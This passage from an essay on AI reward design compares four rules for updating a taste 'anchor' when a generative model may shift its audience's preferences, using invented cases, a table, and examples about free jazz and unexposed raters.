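The table applies the four rules to invented cases. In each, 40% of people originally favour some style over the usual alternative, and taste changes suddenly two years before the update. The second column gives the percentage of the audience that now favours the style, and the third gives the percentage among unexposed people. The remaining columns give the anchor's percentage under each rule. For the weighted rule, the developer collects the same number of comparisons from the audience every month and sets $\gamma$ at 0.95 per month.

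| Case | Audience | Unexposed people | Fixed schedule | Old labels down-weighted | Unexposed raters only | Shared shifts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human artists start a movement | 60% | 60% | 60% | 54% | 60% | 60% |
| The same, but the generator holds its audience back | 45% | 60% | 45% | 44% | 60% | 45% |
| The generator narrows taste | 20% | 40% | 20% | 26% | 40% | 40% |
| The generator widens taste | 60% | 40% | 60% | 54% | 40% | 40% |

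When human artists start a movement and everyone hears it, all four rules work, though the weighted one is a little slow. The rules give different results if the generator keeps playing its audience the old style. The unexposed raters' taste then changes with the movement, but the audience's hardly does, so the two groups share little change for the anchor to follow. A developer who requires both groups to agree can therefore preserve lock-in by accident. Accepting a change that appears only among unexposed people would fix this.

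The shared-shift rule has an advantage when unexposed people's tastes differ from everyone else's to begin with. If they have always liked a style 10 points less, refitting the judge on them would build that difference into the anchor, whereas comparing changes in taste cancels it out. But neither rule will detect a movement that unexposed people never hear about, and both fail gradually if exposed people get onto the panel.

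When the generator narrows taste, updating the anchor on a fixed schedule adds the narrower taste all at once. Down-weighting older comparisons does so gradually, and after five years the original comparisons have less than 5% of the total weight. Both rules based on unexposed people keep the anchor at 40%, which is the main argument for them.

Unexposed raters also keep support for the style at 40% when the generator widens the audience's taste, and in this case that may be a mistake. Whether taste widens or narrows, the audience's preferences have changed and the unexposed raters' haven't. The direction of the change doesn't show which has happened, because a style can gain support when people learn to appreciate it or when they lose interest in everything else. A rule that uses only these percentages therefore can't reliably follow the widening and reject the narrowing.

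Comparisons between two works make the problem worse. Suppose a listener scores pop at 3 and free jazz at 0, the same as silence. The listener will choose evenly between the two styles if jazz rises to 3, but also if pop falls to 0 because the listener is sick of it. Offering silence as an alternative distinguishes these cases. The listener will pick either style over silence about 95% of the time if jazz has risen, but only half the time if pop has fallen. A panel that can answer "neither" is therefore better at detecting a real widening of taste.

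Once a developer has found a change in taste that the anchor should follow, the anchor can sometimes follow it without relying on people whose taste the generator changed. For example, many listeners came to free jazz through human musicians and have never heard the generator. They can judge its free jazz while unexposed pop listeners judge its pop. The generator would then be rewarded for making good free jazz when someone asks for it, but not for increasing the number of people who ask.

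This doesn't work for a style the generator invented, because everyone who knows the style well learned it from the generator. *ProgressGym* (2024), a set of tests for AI systems faced with changing human values, covers both predicting and following moral progress. But predicting how taste will change wouldn't tell a developer whether people are right to admire a new style. The developer would have to check what its admirers had wanted beforehand, whether they can tell good examples from bad, and whether they still like the style after a month away from it with plenty of other music available.

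A more cautious developer could wait to update the anchor until human artists have taken up the style and people who have never heard the generator's version have come to like it. The generator would still have some influence on the anchor, but only after the style had competed with everything else people could listen to. However, the generator's most original work might then go unrewarded for years, as Wordsworth's largely did.
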